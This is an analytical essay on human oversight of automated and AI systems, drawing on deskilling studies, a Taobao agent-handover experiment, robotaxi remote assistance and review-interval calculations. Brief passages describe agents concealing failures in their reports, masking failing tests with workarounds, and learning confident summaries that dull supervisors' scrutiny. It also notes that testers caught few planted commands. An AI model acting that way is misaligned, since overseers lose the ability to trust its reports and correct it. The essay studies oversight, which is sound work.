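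One of Bainbridge's examples is moving a plant's output to a new level. An experienced operator does this smoothly with a few adjustments, while a beginner makes the output swing above and below the target. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has only watched an automatic system for a long time may handle the plant like a beginner. She then struggles to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault or from her own clumsy correction. Something has usually gone wrong by the time she takes over, so she needs more skill than on a normal day.

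A supervisor who returns after leaving an AI system unattended may not know the current situation, may lack the skill to deal with it, or may not be alert or willing enough to intervene. A good briefing can update her knowledge within minutes, but it cannot restore a skill she has not used for a year, and it helps little if she no longer makes an effort.

### Catching up with the current situation

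Someone in control of a process remembers its latest readings and has worked out what will probably happen next and what she will do about it. This understanding takes time to build. Bainbridge reports that plant operators came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A person who has to act at once has only minimal information to go on.

How much this matters depends on how long the system can safely go without a response. Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown where stopping is simple and cheap. If the process can run for several minutes without harm, a person has time to work out what is happening. If a failure develops within seconds, the response has to be automatic and reliable. If such a response is impossible and the failure would be unacceptable, the plant should not be built. When the time available is between seconds and minutes,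 an operator can gain more of it with responses she has practiced on a realistic simulator.

A coding agent that stops at an approval gate is an easy case, because its supervisor can read for half an hour while the repository stays unchanged. A car on a motorway is harder to take over because it keeps moving. At 108 kilometres an hour it covers 30 metres every second, so if the driver needs five seconds to look up and understand the road, the car travels 150 metres before she can make an informed decision. She may grab the wheel well before she understands the situation.

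Developers who supervise coding agents have time to catch up, but they find it laborious. In the Reddit discussions that Park and colleagues studied, maintaining an understanding of the agent's work was one of three demands that developers faced throughout the job. Some read the code and talked with the model while it worked, to stay engaged. Others read the code afterwards, or wrote the difficult architectural parts themselves to force themselves to understand the system. These habits all take time that delegation was supposed to save. Park and colleagues did not measure whether developers who kept up this way caught more faults.

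Developers who have not kept up with an agent's work need shortcuts to check it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers trusted an agent's plan to match what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Both shortcuts fail when the agent has departed from the plan in a way the tests do not cover. One developer in Park and colleagues' sample said that in long sessions the agent started building on its own earlier assumptions. A supervisor who returns late may have to undo several layers of such work, and if errors cluster, another error is also more likely when she returns.

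An automatic system can also mask its own failures. Bainbridge noted that a controller may keep compensating for a fault, so that no trend appears until the process is beyond control. She advised that automatic systems should fail obviously. A coding agent could similarly add a workaround each time a test fails, and its supervisor would return to a set of passing tests.

### Whether skill fades

People recall knowledge more easily when they use it often, and according to Bainbridge, they acquire this kind of knowledge only by using it and seeing the results. Many supervisors of automated plants in 1983 had once run such plants by hand. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automation was "riding on their skills", which later generations of supervisors would never acquire.

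Much of the recent debate about fading skills concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen. The system switched on automatically on some dates and stayed off on others.

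The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. The researchers counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, a measure that does not require a laboratory result.

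| | Poland | Norway, experienced doctors | Norway, less experienced doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of doctors | 19 | 6 | 7 |
| Detection without AI, before exposure | 28.4% (of 795) | 28.3% (of 1,075) | 31.9% (of 678) |
| Detection with AI | 25.3% (of 734) | 26.7% (of 1,088) | 39.5% (of 651) |
| Detection without AI, after exposure | 22.4% (of 648) | 27.2% (of 1,045) | 36.3% (of 476) |

For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI was removed were 0.93 times the odds before it was introduced, with a 95% interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish estimate was 0.69. The Norwegian result is evidence against a lasting loss of that size but doesn't rule out a smaller one. However, the two studies measured different things. For the less experienced doctors, ordinary learning may have hidden some loss, because well over a year passed on average between the first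 phase and the last.

The fall in detection in Poland may have causes other than AI. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before the AI was introduced to 1,382 after. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that this increased workload, rather than the AI, might explain the result (Science Media Centre, 2025). The study has no record of how long the doctors spent inspecting each bowel, so it cannot show whether they hurried. Detection also fell most at the two centres where it had been highest, which would be expected if their earlier figures were partly luck.

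The figures for colonoscopies with AI are also puzzling. In 20 earlier trials, AI raised adenoma detection by 8.1 percentage points on average, but the Polish doctors found fewer adenomas with AI than without it a few months before (25.3% against 28.4%, a gap that could be chance). The doctors' own searching may have declined by more than the AI could make up, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, and the data fit both explanations. Budzyń and colleagues favour the first and add that the earlier trials may have overstated the benefit of AI, because their comparison groups could have suffered the same decline.

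Other direct evidence is scarce. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study, and *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* describes the colonoscopy research as inconsistent.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two results may differ because the Polish doctors still used AI on some days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. The effect may therefore disappear once doctors stop using AI altogether. If so, it looks more like reduced effort among people who usually have help than a lost skill. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the Polish doctors became less motivated and less focused. A supervisor of AI agents is in much the same position as those doctors, because she keeps using the agent and only occasionally has to work without it.

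### Readiness to act

Bainbridge cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if little happened on it. Plants therefore need automatic alarms, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm fails. One traditional answer was to make the operator keep a log, but Bainbridge observes that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

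Merely expecting help may also reduce attention. Budzyń and colleagues cite one experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was on, and another in which mammogram readers detected less when they expected computer support.

Readiness also includes willingness to solve the problem after taking over. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied this in an experiment with 647 customer service workers on Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace. The experiment covered 680,676 chats in August 2024. For the first two weeks, everyone worked without an AI agent. For the next 17 days, 302 randomly chosen workers supervised an agent that handled standard problems, while the other 345 still handled every chat themselves.

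Only 5.8% of the chats were standard enough for the agent, so the supervising workers spent most of their time on the other chats. They could watch the agent's chats on a separate screen and take one over whenever they expected a problem. Two algorithms could also hand a chat to them. One checked for requests the agent couldn't handle, such as a change of subject, and the other checked for frustration or doubts about the service. After a handover, the worker finished the chat.

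In an example from the paper, a customer had paid 653 for a product but received a refund of only 598. The agent replied that the refund had gone through and there was no problem. The customer kept asking, and a worker eventually took over, found that the refund request had left out a service fee, and offered to refund the rest.

The table gives the effects of introducing the agent, relative to workers who did not have it. Ratings run from 1 to 5 and averaged 3.57. A repeat contact means the customer came back about the same problem within seven days, which happened after 43% of chats.

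| | Length of chat | Repeat contacts | Customer rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chats the agent could handle | −15% | No clear change | −0.41 |
| Chats it could not handle | −2% | No clear change | +0.09 |
| All chats | −3% | No clear change | No clear change |

Customers were clearly less satisfied with the agent's chats, even though workers could take over. To find out why, Wang and colleagues divided 11,069 of these chats by how the worker became involved. They matched each with a similar chat that a worker without the agent had handled from the start.

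| How the human became involved | Share of chats | Length of chat | Repeat contacts | Customer rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The algorithm found a request beyond the agent's abilities | 44% | +21% | No clear change | No clear change |
| The algorithm detected frustration or doubt | 9% | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |
| The worker stepped in first | 12% | +10% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
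| Nobody took over | 35% | −48% | No clear change | −0.86 |

(The paper gives the lengths as logarithmic coefficients and reads them directly as percentages, which makes the last one −64.6%. Both tables convert them.)

#### Why technical failures were easier to repair

Requests beyond the agent's abilities usually became apparent early, while the customer was still fairly calm. The worker then had an ordinary problem to solve, and the only visible drawback was a longer chat. The algorithm tended to detect frustration only after several fruitless exchanges. By then the worker had to deal with both the original problem and the customer's anger at how the agent had handled it.

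Workers also did somewhat less in the angry chats. After taking over, they sent 8.9 messages on average, compared with 10.0 after a technical failure. A language model, whose ratings agreed well with those of human annotators, judged that workers took the initiative in 44% of the angry chats and 58% of the technical ones. In the angry chats, they also asked fewer useful questions and offered less specific solutions, but showed about as much empathy.

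Wang and colleagues explain this as learned helplessness, in which people stop trying because they expect to fail. The figures are also consistent with workers having fewer questions left to ask late in a chat, when the customer has already supplied much of the information. Workers also appeared to reply more slowly to angry customers than to technical failures, but the difference was about one second and could be chance.

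The losses in the angry chats are less certain than the overall effects, because customers did not become angry at random. The matching accounted for the customer's first message, the type of problem and the worker's past record, among other things, but could not account for anything that happened later. Customers who lost patience with the agent may have had more complicated problems or shorter tempers, and might have lost patience with a person too. The fall of 0.93 therefore probably overstates the harm done by the agent and the late handover.

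Results were better when workers stepped in first, but the same caution applies because the workers chose which chats to take over. Wang and colleagues conclude that early intervention keeps a chat recoverable. That is plausible, and Alibaba could test it by randomly varying how much frustration triggers a handover.

About 60% of the total loss in ratings, weighted by the number of ratings for each type of chat, came from chats that nobody took over. Only about a quarter came from chats in which the algorithm detected frustration, so late handovers were not the main reason for the lower ratings. Customers whose chats stayed with the agent came back no more often than others, so it had probably solved their problems about as well as a person would. They still rated it much lower, perhaps because of how it communicated, and a supervisor who waits for an alarm would not find out that they were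 dissatisfied.

#### The gain on the other chats

Workers with the agent did slightly better on the chats it could not handle. Their ratings rose by 0.09 points, and the chats became about 2% shorter. They switched away from these chats less often and spent six seconds less per chat on other things, out of an average of roughly 210 seconds. They handled as many chats at once as before, so Wang and colleagues conclude that the agent freed some of their attention.

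Pay may have contributed, because it gave workers a reason to favour the chats the agent could not handle. Pay for those chats still included a quality bonus, while pay for the agent's chats depended on volume. The pay difference does not explain why workers did less for angry customers than for calm ones.

The gain was small but applied to 94% of the chats, so on these estimates it outweighed the large loss on the remaining 6%, although the net change could be chance. If both effects stayed the same as the agent took on more chats, the average rating would drop below its level without the agent once the agent handled more than about 18% of them. The effects might well change, since an agent that handles more chats may free more attention. The agent used a language model from 2024, and current models are much more capable, so the size of the fall in ratings is a poor guide to today's systems.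 The difficulty of taking over a chat with a customer who is already angry probably depends less on the model.

### The argument that agents wear down their supervisors

Mitchell and colleagues go further than Bainbridge, arguing that current agents are designed around their own processing, with little regard for what a supervisor needs to judge them. Most of her decisions are routine, so she falls back on quick, habitual judgement and finds it hard to switch to careful analysis when something unusual appears. They write that "oversight degrades the overseer", as her critical thinking and knowledge of the task also decline with long use.

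Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Suppose a developer trains an agent on its users' approvals. A tired user approves a plan because it reads well, and the training treats her approval as a success. The agent learns to write confident summaries and simple, easy-to-skim plans, which make the next user even less likely to look closely. They present this as a risk and do not show that it has happened.

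They argue that people supervise agents badly and that the work itself makes people worse supervisors over months or years. The experiment in which testers stopped 13.6% of the commands planted in Claude Code is good evidence for the first claim. The second is harder to show, and much of the evidence they cite for it comes from other activities, such as students' use of chatbots and essay writing with a language model, or from developers' own accounts.

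Mitchell and colleagues answer three opposing views. The first is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as it works, and that agents are improving faster than people can adjust. This reply shows that the task is harder, but not that people's abilities decline. The first view has some support from the Norwegian trial and from the finding that experienced users of Claude Code interrupt it more often than newcomers do.

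Others blame the tools and think better explanations and logs would solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but add that explanations can be wrong or create undeserved trust, and that using them takes the same critical thinking that declines with heavy use of AI. No display helps a supervisor who is exhausted or does not know the subject. Even with the whole chat in view, the Alibaba workers did less for angry customers.

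The last objection is that supervision will become unnecessary as training makes AI systems reliably do what people want. Mitchell and colleagues answer that this relies on progress nobody has yet demonstrated, and that training on human preferences inherits the weaknesses of tired raters. Bainbridge's argument raises another problem for the period before AI systems become that reliable. Suppose an improved agent proposes 50 harmful actions instead of 100, but its supervisor sees so few of them that her catch rate falls from 60% to 20%. Forty harmful actions get through in both cases, so the total harm is the same.

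### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Mitchell and colleagues list more than 20 remedies, some for companies that build agents and others for organisations that use them. They tested none of the remedies, and the best available evidence for several comes from studies with other aims.

#### Summaries for the returning supervisor

Mitchell and colleagues want displays that help a user catch up on the work when she returns. They also suggest that an agent finish a logical unit of work before presenting its changes, so that she can judge related actions together. This suits the way many developers already work, but no one has measured whether it helps them catch more of the agent's mistakes. Agents sometimes conceal failures in their reports, so Mitchell and colleagues propose checking agent-written summaries against the raw record of what the agent did.

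#### Deliberate pauses

Some remedies slow the supervisor down on purpose. She might have to write down her own decision before seeing the agent's recommendation, or answer a question such as which assumption her approval depends on. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that users dislike systems that reduce over-reliance, so a company that judges its product by user satisfaction may remove these steps.

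Computer assistance can add more work than it removes. Bainbridge mentions a 1980 study in which people performed worse with a computer's help, because they made the decisions themselves anyway and checking the computer added to their workload. Asking a supervisor to decide first and then compare that decision with the AI's creates the same double work, which is easier to justify for a few irreversible actions than for every command.

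#### Rotation and practice without the system

Organisations could move people between supervision and other tasks, or between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. The Polish centres did something similar, though not as a remedy. After the AI arrived, the doctors still performed 47% of their colonoscopies without it, but their unaided detection rate fell. If the AI caused the fall, frequent unaided work did not prevent it. But no group of doctors used AI every day, so the decline might have been worse without the unaided days.

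Alibaba's workers also handled ordinary chats alongside their supervision. Wang and colleagues argue that this preserves workers' knowledge of customers' problems. Specialised supervisors, they argue, might notice trouble sooner, but might also lose that knowledge and become exhausted by dealing with angry customers. The experiment compared workers with and without the agent, so it did not test these two arrangements against each other. It was also too short to measure a gradual loss of skill.

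Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impractical. In the training studies she cites, simple pictures were enough to teach people to recognise faults that a steady control panel revealed, but faults that develop over time required a moving simulation. Learning to recognise known faults did not prepare people for unknown ones, so she recommended teaching general strategies. For a developer, the nearest equivalent of this practice may be to find and repair a fault in her own project without the agent, since she will have to do that if the agent fails.

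#### Planted errors

An organisation can insert known errors into an agent's work and record whether the supervisor catches them. Anthropic used a version of this method to obtain the 13.6% figure, so it works as a measurement. Mitchell and colleagues also want supervisors who miss the errors to get a break, a different task or retraining, but this use is untested. One supervisor's result would be imprecise. If she catches 10 of 20 planted errors, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 70%.

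Bainbridge considered it a mistake to raise a computer's failure rate artificially to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the computer. Supervisors who approve most of an agent's dangerous commands would benefit from trusting it somewhat less, but they would need to learn afterwards which errors were planted. Otherwise they might blame the agent for errors it did not make and waste time checking work it does well.

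## One supervisor for many machines

Robotaxi companies employ small teams of remote workers to respond to requests for help from large fleets of cars. A car contacts a worker only when its software cannot interpret something, so the worker may be seeing the street for the first time. The industry calls this *remote assistance*, and most companies distinguish it sharply from remote driving. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) compares the staff who support Aurora's driverless trucks to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers. Aurora's staff supply information, and the truck acts on it only if its software finds a safe way to do so.

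### One request from a robotaxi

Suppose a lorry blocks the lane of a car run by Waymo, the leading US robotaxi company. The car's software sends a question to a pool of remote workers, and a program assigns it to a free worker with the right training. She looks at the scene and suggests a path around the lorry. The car's software compares her path with what its sensors now show, then follows it, waits before following it, or rejects it. She returns to the pool, and her next question may come from a car in a different city.

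Waymo's letter to Senator Edward Markey, dated 17 February 2026, describes a real case in which a car held back from a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. When the road was clear, the car reversed to make room, then rejoined the traffic at the worker's suggestion. Workers also get simpler questions, such as whether a passenger has left the car dirty. A specialised team in the United States deals with collisions, the police and towing.

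According to the letter, an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average, and the car's software stays in control in the meantime. The software resolves the vast majority of its questions before anyone answers. It also sends questions in some situations where it could confidently proceed alone. Many questions are therefore requests for a second opinion, but each still joins the queue, at least briefly.

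Tesla gives its remote staff more power than Waymo does. They can change a car's path, move it a short distance forwards or backwards and, as a last resort, steer it themselves. They can take control only when the car is moving at 2 miles per hour or less, and the software then limits its speed to 10 miles per hour. Tesla says this lets a worker move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it. Waymo has a narrower tool, which moves a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles per hour. As of February 2026, Waymo had used it only in training.

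Signal delay matters more for steering than for advice. A remote driver sees the road as it was a moment ago, and her correction takes another moment to arrive. If the signal takes 150 milliseconds each way, a car at 10 miles per hour travels 1.3 metres before it can respond to anything she sees, even if she reacts instantly. While she steers, she is also giving constant guidance, because she can't help any other car.

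Some cars may need this kind of help more than others. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), a notice from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator, describes a Tesla robotaxi that entered commercial service in Austin in September 2026. It has no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals, so a police officer cannot simply get in and drive it away. (The notice opens an inquiry into how Tesla certified the car, not into its remote staff.)

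### How many cars each worker serves

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote workers on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is about 43 cars per worker, which overstates the load if some cars are parked, charging or being cleaned. The fleet provided over 400,000 rides and drove over four million miles a week.

The mileage allows a rough correction. Four million miles a week is about 24,000 miles an hour, averaged around the clock. If a car in service averages 12 miles per hour in city traffic, then on average about 2,000 cars are driving at once, or 28 per worker, with more at rush hour and fewer at four in the morning. But the 70 workers include the team that handles collisions, and each worker can take only the kinds of question she has trained for, so fewer than 70 people are available for any one question.

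These figures also limit how much human help the cars can receive. Seventy people on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week. Spread over 400,000 rides, that is at most 1 minute and 46 seconds per ride, assuming nobody is ever idle. The fleet drives about ten miles for each ride, which takes 50 minutes at 12 miles per hour, so on Waymo's numbers remote workers cannot be driving the fleet. A typical ride could still involve no questions to remote workers or several short ones.

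### What seven companies told Senator Markey

Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote to seven companies on 3 February 2026 with 14 questions about their remote staff. His office published the findings on 31 March in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). The table combines those findings with the companies' letters.

| Company | One-way signal delay | Where the remote staff work |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Not disclosed | Texas, Pennsylvania |
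| May Mobility | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst | Michigan |
| Motional | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms back to it | Nevada |
| Nuro | 200 ms | United States |
| Tesla | Not disclosed | Texas, California |
| Waymo | 150 ms from US sites, 250 ms from abroad | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines |
| Zoox | 333 ms at worst | United States |

Markey's office sees serious risks in this spread of delays and in Waymo's use of workers overseas. Waymo replied that delay depends more on the network than on distance, since its two American sites are over 1,000 miles apart and have the same delay. The office answers that Waymo's overseas signals are still slower. The difference is a tenth of a second, which is small compared with the seconds a worker needs to look and reply. The office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote *driving* dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody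 has established a limit for remote advice.

A car's worst-case wait for a person matters far more than its average wait. Markey asked for both. Waymo gave the average only as "a matter of seconds" and did not give a worst case.

About half of Waymo's remote workers are in the Philippines and hold Philippine driving licences. Waymo says it trains them in the road rules of the places they serve. The other companies require US licences, although Motional makes an exception for a few workers who cannot get one because of a disability.

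None of the seven companies would disclose how often its staff step in. Waymo, Tesla and May Mobility said the figures were commercially confidential. Waymo added that a raw count of requests would reveal little about its software, because the cars resolve most of them alone. That is fair, but Waymo could also publish the number of requests that a person answered. Motional did report that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% now. Without the total number of interactions, these shares show which problems the software has learned to handle but not how often it needs help.

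All seven companies said that their software would reject dangerous advice. Markey's office doubts this because of a case that the National Transportation Safety Board examined, in which a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a remote worker and passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended. The case suggests that the safeguard is weaker when the software needs help with something it could not determine itself. Software can reject a path through a cyclist because its own sensors detect the cyclist, but it has much less information for detecting a wrong answer about something it could not determine.

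Markey (2026) asked NHTSA to investigate the companies' remote operations, and his office announced that he was preparing legislation. In July, NHTSA publicly called on developers to stop driverless cars from interfering with emergency crews, after finding that cars had driven into active emergency scenes and blocked ambulances. On 30 July it announced the first update of its guidance on automated driving since 2017, which includes remote assistance as a topic, according to *Green Lights and Red Flags* (Fischer, 2026). In the official notice, *Updating and Expanding Guidance on Safe Development and Deployment*, NHTSA promises to release draft chapters one at a time and allow a year for public comment.

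Guidance does not bind companies. According to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026), NHTSA also plans binding standards for how driverless cars behave on the road and hopes to finish them before President Trump's term ends. A bill in the House of Representatives addresses the problem of waiting more directly. It would require each operator to run an emergency hotline that responds within 30 seconds, and to keep its cars out of an emergency area within two minutes of an order.

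### When many cars ask at once

An example with invented numbers shows how a team that is usually half idle can fall far behind. Suppose 70 workers support 2,000 cars on the road, each car sends a question every two hours, and each question takes a worker two minutes to answer. The team then receives 1,000 questions an hour, which take 2,000 minutes to answer and keep about 33 of the workers busy.

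The 70 workers can answer at most 2,100 questions an hour. The next table shows the average wait as demand approaches that limit. The waits come from a standard queueing formula that assumes questions arrive at random and answer times vary around an average of two minutes.

| Questions per hour | Workers busy on average | Average wait for a worker |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 33 | Almost none |
| 1,800 | 60 | 2 seconds |
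| 2,000 | 67 | 21 seconds |
| 2,070 | 69 | 1 minute 43 seconds |
| 3,000 | 70 | Grows for as long as the surge lasts |

Delays stay negligible until nearly everyone is busy and then rise steeply. The average delay also doesn't show how long the worst waits are. At 2,000 questions an hour, about a quarter of the cars would wait longer than 30 seconds, so a hotline staffed this tightly would often miss the standard in the House bill.

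If questions triple to 3,000 an hour, the backlog grows by 900 an hour. A car that asks at the end of the first hour waits about 26 minutes. If demand then returns to normal, the workers need another 49 minutes to clear the backlog. The backlog would be shorter if cars resolved some questions while waiting, and longer if stopped cars got in each other's way and generated new questions.

If 2,000 cars send questions independently, the hourly total typically varies by only about 32 around its average of 1,000, so a surge to 2,100 by chance is practically impossible. The danger is a shared cause, such as a storm, a street festival or a software fault, that puts many cars in the same difficulty at once. A company that sets its staffing by the average number of questions is unprepared for this, and one that keeps enough people for a tripled load pays most of them to wait.

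The other way to match supply and demand is to reduce the number of cars. Zoox told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote workers are in real time. If necessary, it makes fewer robotaxis available, brings in more staff or moves work to another centre.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reported that up to 130,000 customers lost electricity and that Waymo cars stopped mid-ride, some in the street with their hazard lights flashing.

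Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's explanation. Its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the power cut caused "a concentrated spike in these requests". A backlog formed, and in some cases the late answers added to the congestion. Waymo eventually paused the service, had its cars pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves.

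This largely matches the calculation. Confirmation requests that were harmless when one car sent them became a problem when a whole fleet sent them within hours. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and it says they had worked well in smaller power cuts. But it published neither the number of requests nor the waiting times, so outsiders can't tell how far demand exceeded capacity. It also attributes the gridlock mainly to the power cut itself, which is plausible, since the police had to direct traffic by hand and the city advised residents to stay at home.

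According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS), some of the robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular cars first. A simple queue that treats every car as a separate case does not show that order. Ten cars stuck in a line may send ten questions, but nine of the answers are useless until the front car moves.

Waymo's main remedy was to give its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This information in effect replaces thousands of separate confirmations and directly addresses their shared cause. But if it is wrong, it could mislead every car that relies on it, whereas a remote worker who misjudges a junction misleads only one.

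### Making the escalation rule depend on the queue

The escalation rule for a single decision treats the burden of asking a person as fixed. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, let it rise and fall with the length of the review queue. They study social media, where people can review only a tiny fraction of posts. They cite 2023 figures from Facebook of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts a month for each reviewer.

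In their model, the software has only the post's type to work with, while a human reviewer learns how harmful the post itself is. The software decides whether to leave the post up for now and whether to send it for review. When a reviewer is free, it also chooses which waiting post she sees. Platforms commonly send reviewers borderline posts, those whose expected harm lies between two fixed thresholds. Lykouris and Weng argue that this wastes reviewers' time in two ways.

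A borderline post may not be worth reviewing. Suppose one type of post does 10 units of harm a day in 20% of cases and 5 units of good a day in the rest. The software keeps these posts because they do more good than harm on average, but the expected loss from keeping one is 0.2 × 10 = 2 units a day. Posts of another type are equally likely to do one unit of harm or one unit of good a day. They are exactly on the border, but the expected loss is only 0.5 units a day, so a reviewer does more good by looking at the first type.

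Fixed thresholds also take no account of how many posts are already waiting. Under Lykouris and Weng's rule, the software sends a post for review only if

weight × expected loss without a review > number of posts of the same type already waiting.

The designer chooses the weight. If the weight is 1, the software sends posts of the first type while fewer than 14 of them are waiting, and posts of the second type while fewer than four of them are waiting. The rule does not require forecasting how many posts will arrive or how many reviewers will be on duty, because the length of the queue reflects both.

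Lykouris and Weng prove a limit on how far their rule can fall behind an ideal plan with the same reviewing capacity. The longer posts stay in circulation, the greater the loss a bad decision can cause. If that time grows a hundredfold, the gap can also grow about a hundredfold for a policy that relies only on software or only on people. The proven limit for their rule grows about tenfold, and no deterministic policy can guarantee slower growth.

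The same idea adds one term to the escalation rule:

p × r × L > c + **w** + (1 − p) × f × D,

where w is the cost of the extra waiting that this question imposes on everyone else. In a quiet hour w is close to zero. In the invented surge, an extra question at the start makes the queue one place longer until it clears 109 minutes later, so it adds 109 minutes of waiting for other cars. If a minute of a stopped car costs $1, w is $109. With a loss of $5,000, a catch rate of 90%, no false alarms and a question that otherwise costs $4, the chance of harm that justifies asking rises from 0.09% to 2.5%.

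A rule based on the current queue would react somewhat late to such a surge. The first questions cause the most delay because they hold up all the later ones, but the queue is still empty when they arrive. An operator who knows that the power has failed can raise the threshold immediately.

Waiting for a human also has different consequences in content moderation and driving. A post stays up or down until someone reviews it, and Lykouris and Weng assume that the reviewer is then always right, whereas a car at a dark junction has to go or stop while it waits. The power cut that lengthens the queue probably also makes going more dangerous, so p and w rise together, and the car may have good reason to avoid both asking and driving on. It then needs a third option, such as parking somewhere harmless. Aurora's trucks are designed to do this if no answer comes, for example by pulling off the motorway,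 but a harmless place may be hard to find in a crowded city.

### Many software agents

Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, argues that human attention becomes the scarce resource when one person supervises hundreds of software agents. The supervisor then has to choose which agents to examine. Foster gives no measurements, but the 2026 figures for single agents allow an estimate.

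In OpenAI's illustration of its own use of Codex, 720 of 10,000 actions needed approval, and an automatic reviewer reduced the number of requests that reached a person to three. Fifty agents that each act every ten seconds take 18,000 actions an hour. At those rates, they would send their supervisor about 1,300 requests an hour, or one every three seconds, without the automatic reviewer, and about five an hour with it.

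Five questions an hour are manageable, so the limit moves to reading the agents' finished work. If every agent works for a fixed time and then waits for a review, the number that one person can keep busy is

(working time + review time) / review time.

The median stretch of work in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds. If every stretch were that long and each review took 30 seconds, a developer could keep two or three agents going. With 45-minute stretches and five-minute reviews, she could manage ten, if five minutes is enough to check 45 minutes of work. Reviewing code also requires more background than answering most robotaxi questions. A remote worker can judge a blocked lane from her screen, but a developer has to remember what each agent was trying to do and why.

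Shared causes affect software agents too. In Anthropic's data, 12% of the agent's own stops were requests for missing credentials or access. If fifty agents use the same password and it expires, all of them may stop within minutes. That surge of requests is easier to handle than the one in San Francisco, because the work usually stays safe while the agents wait and their supervisor can renew the password once for all of them. A mistaken instruction given to all fifty is worse, because the agents may see no reason to ask about it and she could find the same error in fifty places when she starts her reviews.

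## How far apart checks can be

A supervisor with fifty agents must decide how often to check each one's work. Frequent checks take up her time, but mistakes can do more damage the longer they go unnoticed. A short calculation gives the interval that balances her time against the damage, but it works only for mistakes she can still fix when she finds them.

### The best interval between reviews

Let c be the price of one review, λ the average number of errors the agent starts per hour, d the damage each undiscovered error does per hour, and T the number of hours between reviews. Assume for now that a review finds every error and ends the damage.

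Between two reviews the agent starts λT errors on average. An error that starts just after a review runs for almost T hours, and one that starts just before the next review runs for almost none. The average is T/2 hours, so an average error does dT/2 of damage, and all the errors between two reviews do λdT²/2. Adding the price of the review and dividing by T gives

cost per hour = c/T + λdT/2.

As T grows, the first term falls and the second rises. Their sum is lowest where they are equal, at

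**T = √(2c / (λd)).**

Computer engineers use the same square-root rule to decide how often a long computation should save its progress. Suppose a review costs $30, the agent starts one error every 50 hours (λ = 0.02), and each error does $100 of damage an hour. The best interval is √30 hours, or about 5.5 hours.

| Hours between reviews | Reviews, per hour | Damage, per hour | Total, per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
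| 1 | $30.00 | $1.00 | $31.00 |
| 2 | $15.00 | $2.00 | $17.00 |
| 5.5 | $5.45 | $5.50 | $10.95 |
| 8 | $3.75 | $8.00 | $11.75 |
| 24 | $1.25 | $24.00 | $25.25 |
| 168 (one week) | $0.18 | $168.00 | $168.18 |

The supervisor does not need to find the best interval exactly. Reviewing every eight hours raises the total by only 7%, and an interval twice or half the best length raises it by 25%. Errors in estimating the error rate also matter less because the best review frequency depends on its square root, so someone who overestimates the rate fourfold will review only twice as often as she should.

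If errors do damage a hundred times faster, at $10,000 an hour, the best interval shrinks tenfold to about 33 minutes. Reviews and damage together then cost $110 an hour instead of $11, so the agent may no longer be worth running even on the best schedule.

Reviewing five hours of work usually takes longer than reviewing one hour of work. But if each review takes a fixed amount of effort plus a set amount for each hour of work reviewed, the second part adds the same effort per hour of work however far apart the checks are, so only the fixed part belongs in the formula. For a developer, the fixed part is mostly the effort of remembering what the agent was supposed to do.

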